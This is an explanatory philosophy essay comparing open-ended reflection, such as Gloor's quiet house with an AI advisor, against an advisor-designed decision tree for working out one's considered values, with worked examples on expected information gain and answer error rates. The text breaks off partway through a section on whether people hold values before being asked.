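# Structured and open-ended procedures for working out one's considered values

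## What a reflection procedure is, and what it means to give it structure

A reflection procedure is a way for a person to work out what they would value if they thought about it well. It specifies the conditions for thinking and how to use them, and it ends in a statement of what the person values. Philosophers mostly treat such procedures as thought experiments, because the more ambitious ones need more time and help than anyone has. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the process someone else should plan in advance.

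Suppose Ruth, who restores old boats, has saved up for a bigger workshop. The money could protect many strangers from malaria instead, and she can't decide how much their welfare should count against her own projects. One reflection procedure would give her a quiet house, unlimited time and a very capable advisor who answers whatever she asks. She chooses the questions and stops when she is satisfied. In another, the advisor has prepared a decision tree, a branching set of yes-or-no questions in which each full path of answers ends in one ready-made category of values. Ruth answers until she reaches a category, and she takes that category as her values. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022), by the philosophy writer Lukas Gloor, describes versions of both procedures, and the first is close to what he calls his favorite thinking environment.

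### Being wrong about one's own values

Ruth's considered values are the values she would hold after reflecting well. Gloor calls these "idealized values", the ones a person would have if "perfectly wise and informed". Ruth can be uncertain about what they are. Anyone who believes in objective moral truths will find that easy to accept, but people who don't must explain what she could be mistaken about if nothing outside her settles how much strangers count.

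Moral realists hold that moral claims purport to report facts and that at least some of them are true, which is the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), an entry revised in July 2026. Many realists add that the facts don't depend on anyone's opinion. Dancy (2011), in *Moral realism*, compares it to a bomb, which stays dangerous even if everyone agrees that it is safe; general agreement does no more to turn a wrong act into a right one. Anti-realists come in three main kinds, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism*. Noncognitivists think moral judgments don't aim at truth at all. Error theorists think they aim at it and always miss. Non-objectivists accept that there are moral facts but think the facts depend on us, as a diamond's price does and its being made of carbon does not. (The two entries draw the border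 in different places, and a non-objectivist could pass as a realist under the first. For reflection the independence from opinion is what matters, so "realism" below means the stronger view.)

A dealer can be right or wrong about what a diamond is worth, even though its worth depends on what people think. Similarly, what is valuable for Ruth might depend entirely on what she would value after good reflection, in which case her opinion this afternoon could be wrong.

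In *On the limits of idealized values*, Joe Carlsmith (2021) states this idea precisely and calls it idealizing subjectivism. On this view, something is intrinsically valuable relative to a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have certain attitudes in its favor after some process of idealization. The "and because" is essential, since without it a realist could also accept the claim, on the grounds that an idealized Ruth would simply notice a value that was already there.

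Carlsmith lists cases where people seem to be wrong about their own values in this sense. Denny, whose case is close to Ruth's, is inclined to spend $10,000 on a grand piano. He knows the money would save several lives in expectation, and he would want to donate it if he imagined those lives more vividly. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would drop it if she realized that she mostly wants to impress a friend. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy, but the puppy is an unconscious robot. Carlsmith points out that only Alfred's case fits the simple pattern of a mistake about means, where someone has a fact wrong and so fails to get what he wanted. To call Denny mistaken, one must already think that vivid imagining improves his judgment rather than merely changing it. So the choice of procedure partly determines what the error was.

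There may also be no single answer to find. In the overview of his series, *Moral Anti-Realism* (2022), Gloor uses the slogan that morality is "real" but under-defined, meaning that some moral questions have several defensible answers. He compares this to athletic fitness, which a marathon runner and a sprinter can each pursue without either misunderstanding it. One person's values can also be under-defined, if the facts about her don't determine a unique set. Ruth might finish one careful run of reflection committed to giving and another, equally careful, committed to boats, or she might stay torn however long she thinks. Gloor treats this as a matter of degree, and as harmless when it doesn't affect what the person does.

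Reflection can lead to different endings through path dependence, in which the result depends on the order in which questions, arguments or experiences arrive. Gloor's example is reading the philosophers Derek Parfit or Peter Singer after the blog LessWrong instead of before it. He suggests that what a person reads first may have more influence if her attachment to her principles hardens each time she brings them into line with her other beliefs.

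### Environment and strategy

Gloor divides a reflection procedure into two parts. The reflection environment is the time, tools, company, and options the person has available. The reflection strategy is how the person uses them. Two people in the same quiet house with the same advisor share an environment, but they follow different procedures if one spends a year on the best arguments against her own view while the other asks for better defenses of his.

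Nobody can run the full version of this today, since Gloor means what we would do with unlimited time and resources. People can now narrow down where such a process would probably take them, and he thinks this is worth doing whenever the clarity gained justifies the delay. Replying to a reader, he named Ruth's question, whether to be altruistic or self-oriented, as the most straightforward example of something a person may settle early, because it is urgent and its difficulty has little to do with complicated philosophy or future technology. He grants that some arguments, or getting to know people who live in hardship, might still change someone's mind, but Ruth can look into those this year.

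### What someone else can fix

Structure is the degree to which someone other than the person reflecting fixes the course of the reflection in advance. This designer can be a person, a group or an AI advisor, and may fix the questions, their order, which answers count, what information the person receives along the way, and when to stop. An open-ended procedure has little structure. If Ruth writes herself a strict questionnaire and sticks to it, her procedure is still open-ended in this sense, because she is free to discard the questionnaire.

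A decision tree is an extreme case because its designer fixes nearly everything. Most real procedures fix some parts and leave others open. Nagaraj (2025), in *A comment on “Algorithms as a Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium”*, recalls using a magazine's decision tool in middle school to help his father choose a car. The magazine picked the factors, such as fuel efficiency, comfort and looks, and scored every car on each. Readers supplied only the weights, and the car with the highest weighted sum won. The magazine controlled the questions and the information, but readers had real freedom in their answers.

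*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) separates the parts differently, varying how loosely the reflection was worded while keeping the agenda and time limit the same. In this experiment, people read a primer on a policy, reflected for seven minutes and then discussed the policy in groups of three. Some reflected by writing whatever they liked in response to three set questions, about their current view, about what they knew, didn't know and were assuming, and about how an opponent might reason. Others talked with a language model instructed to be non-directive. The conversation was much more loosely worded, but it had the same underlying agenda because the researchers had made the written questions by translating the model's instructions.

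A person can decide when to stop even if they don't control other parts of the procedure. In the study of *Reflecti-Mate* (2026), a conversational agent for people facing big personal decisions, participants first wrote down their thoughts without help, and the agent joined in only after they said they had no more. One version of the agent kept a profile of how each user was reflecting and used it to choose when to broaden the conversation and when to press for detail.

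Information is probably the easiest part to overlook. If two trees contained identical questions but one opened with ten minutes of film from a malaria ward, Denny might well end up with different values depending on which he used.

### Two scales that look like one

"Structured" and "open-ended" describe the environment. Gloor uses "conservative" and "open-minded" to describe the person's strategy. A conservative reasoner guards some of her opinions, called convictions, against change during further reflection. An open-minded reasoner tries to learn as much as possible before she privileges any view. A reader objected that the only way to form a conviction would be to hard-code one's mind against new arguments. Gloor replied that he meant something much weaker, roughly that one is very confident one won't change one's mind and wants any change to come about in a way one endorses. For example,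 he wouldn't much mind if peer pressure got him to like beetroot, but he would mind if it changed his moral convictions.

A person can follow a conservative or an open-minded strategy in either a structured or an open-ended environment. Suppose Ruth is sure she will never give up boats altogether, whatever strangers need. In the quiet house, she can hold that fixed and use the advisor to work out the rest, which is a conservative strategy in an open-ended environment. In the tree, she can protect her conviction only if some question addresses it and some ending allows for it. An open-minded Ruth would be ready to change her mind in the tree, but would have little to base the change on beyond the information in the questions. The terms are easy to confuse. Gloor himself once writes that someone who defers completely to reflection follows a "maximally open-ended" strategy, which by his own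 definitions should be "open-minded".

The scales have one real connection. Open-minded reflection has to end in some values, so the person must start forming convictions as the end gets closer. If realism were true, she would form them once she knew enough to see the right answers. Without realism, Gloor finds no obvious moment to do so. Ruth has to choose the moment herself in an open-ended environment, but in a tree the designer has chosen it for her, and she reaches the last question whether or not she has made up her mind.

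### Bad results, and who has control

Two kinds of result worry people who think about these procedures. A fanatical result is a set of values that lets one aim override all others, including respect for people who disagree. Gloor separates the question of what a person's life goals are from the question of how to treat people who don't share them. A fanatic lets the answer to the first question settle the second, and feels entitled to use underhanded means. Ruth could give away everything she owns for malaria nets without being a fanatic. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the historical record, makes a similar point about Martin Luther King Jr., whose views were radical for his time but who stayed open to evidence and opposed violence. The essay's definition of fanaticism is narrower, since it also requires absolute certainty and a division of humanity into a sacred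 "us" and an evil "them".

The label "fanatic" has a poor history, though. In *Fanaticism and Sacred Values*, Katsafanas (2019) describes how American abolitionists and defenders of slavery called each other fanatics. He thinks philosophers can still make the concept precise, and he may be right, but someone would still have to judge who fits it. In 1836 John Calhoun told the US Senate that the abolitionists were waging a war of "religious and political fanaticism". If he had designed a decision tree for working out one's values, he would presumably have left out abolition as a possible conclusion.

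Decision theorists use "fanaticism" in an entirely different sense, one compatible with being civil to everyone. In *In Defense of Fanaticism*, Wilkinson (2020) defines it as preferring a tiny probability of arbitrarily large value to a guarantee of a modest amount, and he argues that avoiding such preferences brings severe problems of its own.

An unintended result is one that the person reached by a route they would have rejected beforehand, such as manipulation, addiction or haste, even if they may well approve afterwards. Gloor imagines someone who asks for a virtual-reality experiment about pleasure and pain, then spends centuries in pleasure simulations and forgets most of their ideals. He also imagines people who find the setting so alienating that they lock in some values on impulse, to be done with it. Unintended results can be mild, and a person can reach fanatical values by a route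 they chose knowingly, so a safeguard against one kind of result doesn't necessarily protect against the other.

The remaining factor is control, the ability to steer the result knowingly. Ruth's answers in the tree affect where she ends up, but she doesn't control the result because, unlike the designer, she can't see where a "yes" leads. Someone taking a personality quiz similarly can't tell which answer leads to which type. In an open-ended procedure, the designer no longer controls the result, but Ruth doesn't fully control it either. Although she chooses every step, she may have little idea where a year of conversations and experiments will take her.

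Gloor states the trade-off between the two extremes in a footnote. He writes that the tree "can be designed to reliably avoid outputting fanaticism or unintended reflection results", but he assumes that many people, himself included, would not want to go through it, because it imposes too much structure and gives them too little understanding to control the outcome. He doesn't argue for either claim at length, and the second is a guess about what people would choose. Both claims seem to depend on the fact that the designer writes the endings. A designer who can leave out fanatical endings can leave out others too, and Ruth, answering yes or no, would have no way to notice.

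## The case for open-ended reflection

Gloor's "favorite thinking environment" leaves the person in charge of nearly everything. *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* sets it somewhere comfortable and good for creative work, such as a Google campus or a mansion on a forest lake. The person has a superintelligent AI advisor that is fluent in the various schools of philosophy and programmed to be as value-neutral as an advisor can be. The only firm requirement is that someone give the advisor a precise specification of values at the end, such as a utility function, which assigns a number to every outcome. Those values then count as the person's considered values.

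Ruth can use much of the equipment to experiment on herself. The advisor can build simulated copies of her, including her younger self, and give them different lives. She could find out what she would value if she had been born a man or into a much poorer family, which Gloor suggests as a test for bias. She could give a copy a sharper mind or new kinds of emotion. She could also talk to simulated historical figures, or study how other people's reflection ended and how much their circumstances influenced the outcome. The copies write up what they learned, and Ruth uses their reports when she makes her final decision.

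Ruth can also test for path dependence, which nobody can do in an ordinary life because it happens only once and in one order. One copy might read Peter Singer at twenty and discover boats at thirty, while another does the reverse. If both would give the workshop money away, the order probably didn't matter much for that question. If they disagree, Ruth has learned that her own answer depends partly on the order of her experiences, although she still has to decide which copy to listen to.

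Some experiences may be too hard to convey in a report. For those cases, Gloor lets the person hand over authority to a copy, provided she trusts the experiment. Ruth's considered values could then come from a copy who spent forty years nursing malaria patients, and Ruth herself might not fully understand them. That is a large concession for a procedure whose main attraction is that the person stays in charge. If the copies are conscious, one who lives through a simulated childhood with malaria would also suffer as a real child does, and Ruth would need a view about that before she ran the experiment.

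### Questions nobody has asked yet

The best argument for open-ended reflection is that people often don't know which questions matter. Prepared questions can only lead a person to answers that somebody has already thought of. Gloor thinks open-minded reflection is clearly right for anyone who doesn't fully grasp the options, and an open-minded person needs an environment where she can look for the missing ones.

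He quotes a good example, though for another purpose. In the late eighteenth century the philosopher Jeremy Bentham considered what could justify treating animals as if they didn't matter. He rejected two tests, whether they can reason and whether they can talk, and asked instead, "Can they suffer?" Someone who worked honestly through the first two questions might have concluded that she owed animals nothing. Answering them more carefully wouldn't necessarily have helped, because she needed a different question.

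Science can have the same effect. Gloor mentions research on the neuroscience of pleasure, which can show a person that she had been reasoning from much too simple a picture of human motivation, even though the research doesn't imply any particular view of well-being.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes the historical argument more broadly. *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) introduces an interview with him using the example of Immanuel Kant, who argued early for universal democracy but also thought that women had no place in civil society. MacAskill's own example, in a passage collected in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but defended slavery on the grounds that some people couldn't have good lives without it. If effort and intelligence didn't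 protect these two from such mistakes, Ruth can't assume that her own mistakes will be on any list her contemporaries would write.

Gloor brought up Bentham because Bentham's views complicate this story. Bentham already favored equal rights for women, the abolition of slavery and, in an unpublished essay, the decriminalization of homosexual acts. He reached these views without a superintelligent advisor, so perhaps a careful person can get quite far with the ideas available today. But Bentham looks prescient in hindsight because readers today agree with him. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that people formed by modern values will naturally see history as progress toward those values.

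A superintelligent designer could presumably think of questions for the decision tree that neither Bentham nor Ruth would, but the advisor in the quiet house is also superintelligent and can suggest the same questions. The designer's intelligence is therefore less of an advantage for the tree than it seems. With the advisor, Ruth may ignore the suggestions or never ask for any.

A second argument for freedom concerns what happens afterwards. Suppose the tree and the quiet house both lead Ruth to give the money away. After the quiet house, she can remember what changed her mind, return to it when she has doubts, and notice if it depended on something false, whereas the tree leaves her with only the verdict. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE. The priest might agree after a million years of thought, but that doesn't make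 the argument persuasive to him now. They suspect that many people would find their own more reflective selves alien and wouldn't follow those selves' advice. Someone buying a birthday present for her partner might strongly suspect that endless reflection would leave her unable to justify favoring him over a stranger, and buy the present anyway.

So a person is more likely to accept and act on values if she has followed the steps that led to them. This counts against the tree and also against some of what Gloor permits. Ruth might find a report from a copy with a vastly improved mind as hard to understand as the tree.

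### Dai's case for waiting

Wei Dai, who has written a good deal about moral uncertainty, was the commenter on Gloor's post who worried about hard-coding. His larger concern was that it can't be right or safe to form moral convictions while one is so confused about basics such as consciousness and "measure" or "reality fluid", roughly the idea that some worlds or observers might exist to a greater degree than others. A person who doesn't know which beings are conscious doesn't know whose welfare is at stake in her choices. Dai also thinks technology may one day make him intelligent enough to come up with many new arguments and understand the old ones better. He is reluctant to form any convictions until that happens, or until he has almost no hope that it will.

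Gloor agreed with him about consciousness and measure, and would defer on both because everyone may be confused about them and neither seems urgent. But he thinks many other questions don't depend on them. A person can reasonably settle one of those early if the answer would be useful soon and she knows the options well enough to think a new argument is unlikely to overturn her answer or recast the question.

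Besides Ruth's choice between altruism and her own projects, he offered three other examples. One was whether to reason about morality in a realist or an anti-realist way. Nobody can begin to reflect without some framework, so he sees no safe default to use while undecided. Another was whether to accept evidential cooperation in large worlds, a proposal from decision theory. It holds that people have reason to cooperate with distant agents who reason similarly, because each one's choice is evidence about what the others will do. Someone who accepts it has less need to work out her own values, since she should do whatever she is best placed to do for a range of value systems.

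Gloor's most controversial candidate was population ethics, which concerns how many people there should be and which ones. He thinks giving people what they want is a pretty good guide when the population is fixed, but fails when a choice affects who will exist, because then the number of new people and their attitudes are not yet settled. Some possible happy people would be grateful to exist, while others would say that never being born would have been fine too. Philosophers have also proved impossibility theorems showing that certain sets of attractive principles in population ethics can't all be satisfied at once. Gloor expects thoughtful people to keep taking different sides, and he doesn't see what mistake they would be making.

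This doesn't quite answer Dai, who worried that an argument might change his own view. An argument could do that even if none ever brings all careful thinkers to one view of population ethics, as may well be the case. Gloor's condition about knowing the options also depends on the person's judgment of herself, and Kant would presumably have been confident that he met it. Gloor does suggest a check, the "Ideological Turing test", in which a person tries to describe an opposing view so well that its supporters would take her for one of them. This is a good check on whether she understands existing views, but the views Dai is waiting for may not exist yet.

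Waiting can do harm, however. While Ruth keeps an open mind, her savings will still go somewhere, even if only into a bank, and people will catch malaria. A person who forms a conviction in Gloor's weak sense can also still give it up. Gloor seems to have the better argument on a question like Ruth's, where the confusion about consciousness has little bearing and delay could lead to deaths. On population ethics, Dai's caution looks more reasonable.

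### The long reflection

MacAskill and fellow philosopher Toby Ord have proposed that humanity as a whole do something like what Dai does. In this "long reflection", humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then take its time to work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible on a huge scale, such as settling other star systems. Ord introduced the idea in his book *The Precipice*, writing that safety would give humanity "room to breathe" (quoted in *For A Deep Reflection*).

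MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris that perhaps ten billion people would debate these questions for 10,000 years. He compared this to a person who thinks for at least a few minutes before choosing a career. The comparison is roughly fair, because if humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years equals about seven hours of an eighty-year life. In another interview he suggested a million years, which would equal about a month.

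The proposal is open-ended in much the same way as Gloor's environment. In the remarks MichaelA gathered, MacAskill says that humanity should commit only to things that seem good on almost any view, such as better knowledge, more empathy and more time, rather than to any one method of moral reasoning. He would have AI systems supply arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences, while people kept the final judgment or handed it over very gradually. Telling an AI to work out what is right and then do it strikes him as reckless, even though he has some sympathy for moral realism.

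But a whole civilization can't deliberate quite as freely as Ruth. If one impatient group left for other stars 300 years into the deliberation, the others would lose some of the options they were trying to preserve. The process would therefore need at least one strict rule, against irreversible acts, and someone to enforce it for thousands of years.

MacAskill now treats the long reflection as one version of a broader idea. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines viatopia as any state of society on track for a nearly best future, whatever that future turns out to be. His provisional list of its features includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and organizing collective deliberation so that better arguments win over time. This last feature would require some structure, since somebody has to design the debates.

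Gloor objected to one use of this reasoning before he wrote about reflection procedures. Some people argued that even someone who suspects that preventing suffering matters most should put preventing human extinction first, because wiser descendants could always decide later not to spread suffering through space. Gloor replied that this option helps mainly in futures where careful and compassionate people are in control after a long period of reflection, and most of the worst outcomes have already been avoided in those futures. He was more worried about futures in which events pass a point of no return before anyone has finished thinking. He granted that keeping options open has value, but less than its advocates claimed. The same caution applies to Dai's policy, because a person who waits for better conditions assumes that they will arrive.

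### Whether free reflection would bring people together

In those early interviews, MacAskill hoped that very well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. He said that if they didn't, he would begin to doubt that a correct view exists. By 2025, he and Moorhouse thought that even under good conditions, people were unlikely to converge widely on the right view and be motivated to act on it.

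Advocates of open-ended reflection take little comfort from existing agreement about values. Almost everyone favors health and wealth, but these are useful for nearly any purpose. Someone who cares only about pleasure and someone who cares only about satisfying preferences will both pay for hospitals. With technology powerful enough to pursue either aim to its limit, the first might create beings in undifferentiated bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. People also have practical reasons to conform. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890, when its president announced a divine revelation after intense pressure from the US government. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

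The Forethought essay compares people today to walkers who set out from the same spot and have gone ten metres. They are still close together, but that is little evidence of where they will be after a hundred miles. If every step were random, the typical distance between two walkers would grow with the square root of the number of steps, so 10,000 times as much reflection would leave them about 100 times as far apart. This assumes nothing draws them toward the same place. Even a weak, steady pull would eventually stop them from drifting further apart. The comparison is a good reason not to trust present agreement, but it isn't evidence for or against such a pull.

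Moral truth could lead people to agree if realism is correct. But Moorhouse and MacAskill think the truth might then seem so strange that people who learned it wouldn't care to act on it, or that people would avoid learning it. Without realism, agreement would have to come from what human beings have in common, and Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this is specific enough. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of an enormous range that includes many nobody has had. They may also reflect differently, one giving more weight to her intuitions and the other to simplicity.

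Superintelligent advice would correct factual mistakes and errors in reasoning, which may cause much of today's disagreement. Each person might run billions of simulated reflections from different starting points. But people would choose their own advisors, and Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that politicians tend to choose advisors who already share their worldview.

Their standard is demanding because they assume that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so people who agreed on nearly everything could still miss most of it. Ruth and her neighbor might agree about every decision they will ever face and still fail to converge in this sense. The point about different ways of reflecting is more troubling for Ruth's purposes, because it applies to a single person too. Two copies of her could start with identical opinions, weigh intuition against simplicity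 a little differently, and end up with very different views.

Disagreement would matter less if people could trade. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that people with fairly ordinary values keep the Milky Way, while a group that wants the greatest total welfare takes the other galaxies, and each gets almost everything it wanted. They think the most likely route to a very good future is some convergence in values followed by bargains like this. Such bargaining could still go badly if people make threats, for example to torture animals unless they are given resources. Open-ended reflection could therefore end well without agreement, as long as people are willing to live with others' conclusions. Fanatical conclusions would undermine that willingness.

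### When to stop

Sooner or later Ruth has to write her specification, and nothing in the quiet house tells her when.

If she stops when her opinions haven't changed for a year, she may only have run out of imagination or got tired. If she waits until her copies agree, she could wait forever. Gloor's rule of weighing clarity against delay works in ordinary life because delay does harm. In his favorite environment the outside world is paused, so nobody catches malaria while she thinks, and by the same rule she should continue as long as there is anything useful left to learn. She could ask the advisor to tell her when to stop, but if she couldn't overrule it, she would have given it one of the main things a designer controls.

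Gloor doubts that the urge to continue reflecting would fade by itself. More time and information might not change how it feels to contemplate what to value, and many people would probably go on worrying that they were doing it wrong. A person can decide to stop, as people do when they decide to marry or publish a book. But two copies of Ruth who stopped in different years might end up with different values, though neither would have made a mistake that the other could identify.

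This is why Gloor cares so much about a person's reasons for putting the decision off. He thinks it is a bad reason that everything still feels a bit arbitrary to her, if she hasn't considered that the feeling may last until she gets into the habit of forming views. Other bad reasons, he thinks, are that other people have different moral intuitions, or an unexamined belief that nothing would matter if moral realism were false. Good reasons are that she has tried to form an opinion and is still unsure, or that she suspects her picture of the options is incomplete or misguided.

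Gloor offers this list on the assumption that his own form of anti-realism is correct, and the item about other people's intuitions depends heavily on that assumption. If there are moral facts, disagreement with thoughtful people is some evidence that one is wrong about them. A reader who is unsure about realism can't dismiss such disagreement as easily as Gloor does.

There are also bad reasons for deciding early, such as believing that if there are no objective moral truths, one can't be wrong about one's values, or that a rational agent must have a complete utility function. Gloor accepts two better reasons. Some people know the options well and can't help being convinced by one of them. Others hold views that feel too important to risk in a reflection procedure, and don't trust themselves to resist unwanted changes of opinion during it.

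## The case for tight structure: an advisor's decision tree

With a decision tree, Ruth doesn't have to decide when to stop or plan the inquiry herself. In *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated*, Gloor points out that people are more used to applying their intuitions to the basic questions of moral philosophy than to arranging a series of virtual-reality experiments. He uses this to defend people who form some convictions early, but it also supports using a decision tree. Ruth probably knows better whether she ought to keep a promise than which copies of herself to create and how much to trust them.

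### Building the tree

The advisor starts by listing the categories of values it considers admissible, meaning it would be content for someone to end up with any of them. Then it writes yes-or-no questions that separate the categories. A question separates two categories if people who hold one would say yes and people who hold the other would say no. Finally, the advisor orders the questions and assigns each full path of answers to a category.

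A small tree for Ruth might have three questions:

- Strangers: should a stranger's welfare count as much in your decisions as your own?
- Animals: should an animal's pain count as much as equally bad pain in a human being?
- Promises: should you break a promise whenever that would do slightly more good than keeping it?

Her answers can combine in eight ways.

| Strangers | Animals | Promises | Category of values |
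|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | Do the most good for humans and animals alike; break promises when that does more good |
| yes | yes | no | Do the most good for humans and animals alike; keep promises |
| yes | no | yes | Do the most good, humans before animals; break promises when that does more good |
| yes | no | no | Do the most good, humans before animals; keep promises |
| no | yes | yes | Own life first, then humans and animals alike; break promises when that does more good |
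| no | yes | no | Own life first, then humans and animals alike; keep promises |
| no | no | yes | Own life first, then humans, then animals; break promises when that does more good |
| no | no | no | Own life first, then humans, then animals; keep promises |

If Ruth answers no to all three questions, she can buy the bigger workshop, provided she hasn't promised the money to anyone. If she says yes only to the question about strangers, the money probably goes to malaria nets. If she also says yes to the one about animals, it might go to improving conditions on chicken farms.

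A tree in which nobody answers more than n yes-or-no questions has at most 2ⁿ endings, so ten questions can separate 1,024 categories and twenty can separate more than a million. A designer with 100 categories needs at least seven questions on some paths, since six give only 64 endings. The advisor can also ask a different second question after a yes than after a no. It would then have to write up to 2ⁿ − 1 questions. For Ruth's tree that is seven, though she would still see only three.

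Questions can narrow down a quantity too. If Ruth says that a stranger counts at least half as much as she does, the advisor can ask about three-quarters next. Ten such questions would locate the weight she gives a stranger to within about a thousandth, though she probably doesn't have a weight that precise.

The advisor can now easily rule out results it considers dangerous. Suppose it worries about people who want to do the most good for everyone and will break any promise for a slight gain. Two of the eight categories fit that description. The advisor can delete them and send those paths to the matching categories for people who keep promises. Ruth would still see the question about promises, but if she had answered yes to the question about strangers, her answer about promises would make no difference, and nothing on the screen would show this.

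Every path through the tree ends in a category on the list, so no mood, misreading or clever argument can take Ruth anywhere else. This gives the designer the guarantee that Gloor mentions. The guarantee covers the values Ruth has at the end of the tree, and it may or may not keep her from becoming a fanatic afterwards.

### Choosing the next question

The advisor could do better than a fixed order by choosing each question in light of the previous answers. The usual method is to ask the question with the greatest expected information gain, a measure that *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) traces to the statistician Dennis Lindley in 1956. It uses entropy, which here measures how unsure the advisor is about Ruth's category. If the advisor gives category i the probability pᵢ, the entropy in bits is

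H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

This comes to 3 bits when all eight categories are equally likely, and to zero when the advisor is certain. The expected information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it, weighting each answer by its probability. If Ruth's category fully determines her answer, the gain depends only on q, the probability that she says yes:

EIG = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

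Suppose the advisor thinks there is a 50% chance that Ruth will say yes about strangers, a 20% chance about animals and a 10% chance about promises. The animals question has an expected gain of −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8, or about 0.72 bits. The expected gain is about 0.47 bits for the promises question and 1 bit for the strangers question. The advisor asks about strangers first, because 1 bit is the most that any yes-or-no question can yield.

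People sometimes answer wrongly, and *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (Grand, Pepe and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the gain that allows for this. If Ruth answers wrongly with probability e, the gain is H(e + (1 − 2e)q) − H(e), where H(x) is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer with probability x of yes. When e is 5%, the three questions yield about 0.71, 0.49 and 0.30 bits. Their order stays the same, but the advisor learns less from each answer.

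Grand and colleagues used the formula in a version of the game Battleship, where one player asks yes-or-no questions about hidden ships and a partner who can see the board answers. Some older language models asked poor questions. For example, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's could not have given it any new information. The researchers largely fixed this by having the model propose several questions and picking the one with the highest expected gain. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to imitate an ideal questioner, but the skill did not carry over to kinds of puzzles left out of training. A superintelligent advisor would presumably ask better questions than these models. But it would have to come up with the list of values a person might hold itself, whereas the possible boards in Battleship are known in advance.

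Expected information gain also measures how much the advisor learns about Ruth, which can differ a lot from how much Ruth learns. The advisor asked about promises last because it was already fairly sure of her answer. If it stopped asking once it was 90% sure of each answer, it would assign her to a promise-keeping category without asking her about promises. An advisor to an eighteenth-century landowner might likewise have skipped asking whether animals can suffer, or whether that matters, because his answer was so predictable, even though thinking about it might have changed his mind.

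Another difficulty arises if Ruth changes her mind along the way. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2024) tested adaptive questioning on simulated people in *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation*. The simulated people chose between pairs of cases, such as two patients who need the same kidney. Each gave every feature of a case a weight and chose the case with the higher total. A program tried to work out the weights from between 5 and 50 comparisons, which it chose either at random or with one of two adaptive methods.

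The adaptive methods did better than random questioning before the researchers changed the weights partway through. With five features, the better adaptive method recovered and overtook random questioning within about 20 comparisons on average, even when the new weights were unrelated to the old ones. With ten features, both adaptive methods often did no better than random questioning after a late or drastic change, and sometimes did worse. Adaptive questions depend on earlier answers, so outdated answers affect the adaptive methods more.

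The adaptive version works best on people whose answers wouldn't change along the way, which is awkward for a procedure meant to help someone reflect. If the questions make Ruth think, some of her early answers may no longer be true of her by the end.

### Wrong answers

Suppose Ruth has stable values, but each question has a 5% chance of getting an answer from her that she would take back on rereading it. If the mistakes are independent, she gets all ten questions of a longer tree right with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The other 40% of the time, she may well end up in the wrong category.

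The advisor could ask every question three times and take the majority answer. A result would then be wrong only if Ruth slipped at least twice. The chance of a correct majority is 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%, and the chance of ten correct majorities is about 93%. Ruth would have to answer thirty questions instead of ten. If the advisor asked a third time only when her first two answers differed, she would answer about twenty-one on average.

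An error rate of five percent may be optimistic. In the Battleship study, people who could see the whole board answered 92.5% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. At that rate, Ruth would get ten in a row right only 46% of the time.

Moral questions seem to be worse. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), participants decided which of two patients should get a kidney, making 60 choices per session for up to ten sessions. The researchers kept repeating six of the choices, swapping the patients' positions and shuffling the features to make the repeats harder to notice. Keswani and colleagues report that for certain repeated choices, people departed from their usual answer 10–18% of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. With error rates like these, Ruth's chance of ten right answers would be between 14% and 35%. But departing from one's usual answer isn't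 always a mistake, and there is no board to check Ruth's values against.

Majority voting removes only independent errors. If the advisor words the strangers question as "Would you let a child die of malaria so that you can have a bigger workshop?", the slant might push Ruth into the wrong answer 60% of the time. Asking three times with the same slant and taking the majority answer would raise that to about 65%. *Measuring Labile Values* lists random error, systematic error and unduly extreme judgments as separate effects a questioner can cause. Asking again helps with random error. To correct for the slant, the designer would need wordings that slant in different directions, and would have to know which way each one slants.

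Ruth's errors can also be linked because she remembers her first answer and repeats it to seem consistent, or because she is in a bad mood all afternoon. Spreading the questions over several days would help with both. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) repeated six kidney choices twice within each of five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. A designer could borrow this pattern, since answers that differ within an hour suggest a slip, while answers that differ only between days suggest that something in the person has changed. If Ruth has changed her mind since Monday, the advisor should probably use her later answers instead of a majority of all of them.

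### When people have no answer yet

All of this assumes that Ruth already has an answer to each question and that careful questions from the advisor will reveal it without changing it. *Knowing What You Want* (2011) calls this assumption "an article of faith" among people who study values. Several psychologists and decision analysts (people who help others work through hard choices step by step) think the assumption is often false, and their work contains the strongest case for structure.

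Baruch Fischhoff's 1991 essay *Value Elicitation*, subtitled "Is There Anything in There?", quotes a survey question that asks people to recall the last time they tired easily and say what they would have paid to avoid it that one time. Most people could probably come up with a figure, but they probably had none in mind before they were asked. Fischhoff observes that different disciplines make different assumptions about what values there are to elicit, and so run different risks of reading too much or too little into the answers. Slovic adds in *The Construction of Preference* that ways of asking that should be equivalent often get systematically different answers. If Ruth's answer depends on the method, it is unclear which answer reflects her real preference, or whether she had one.

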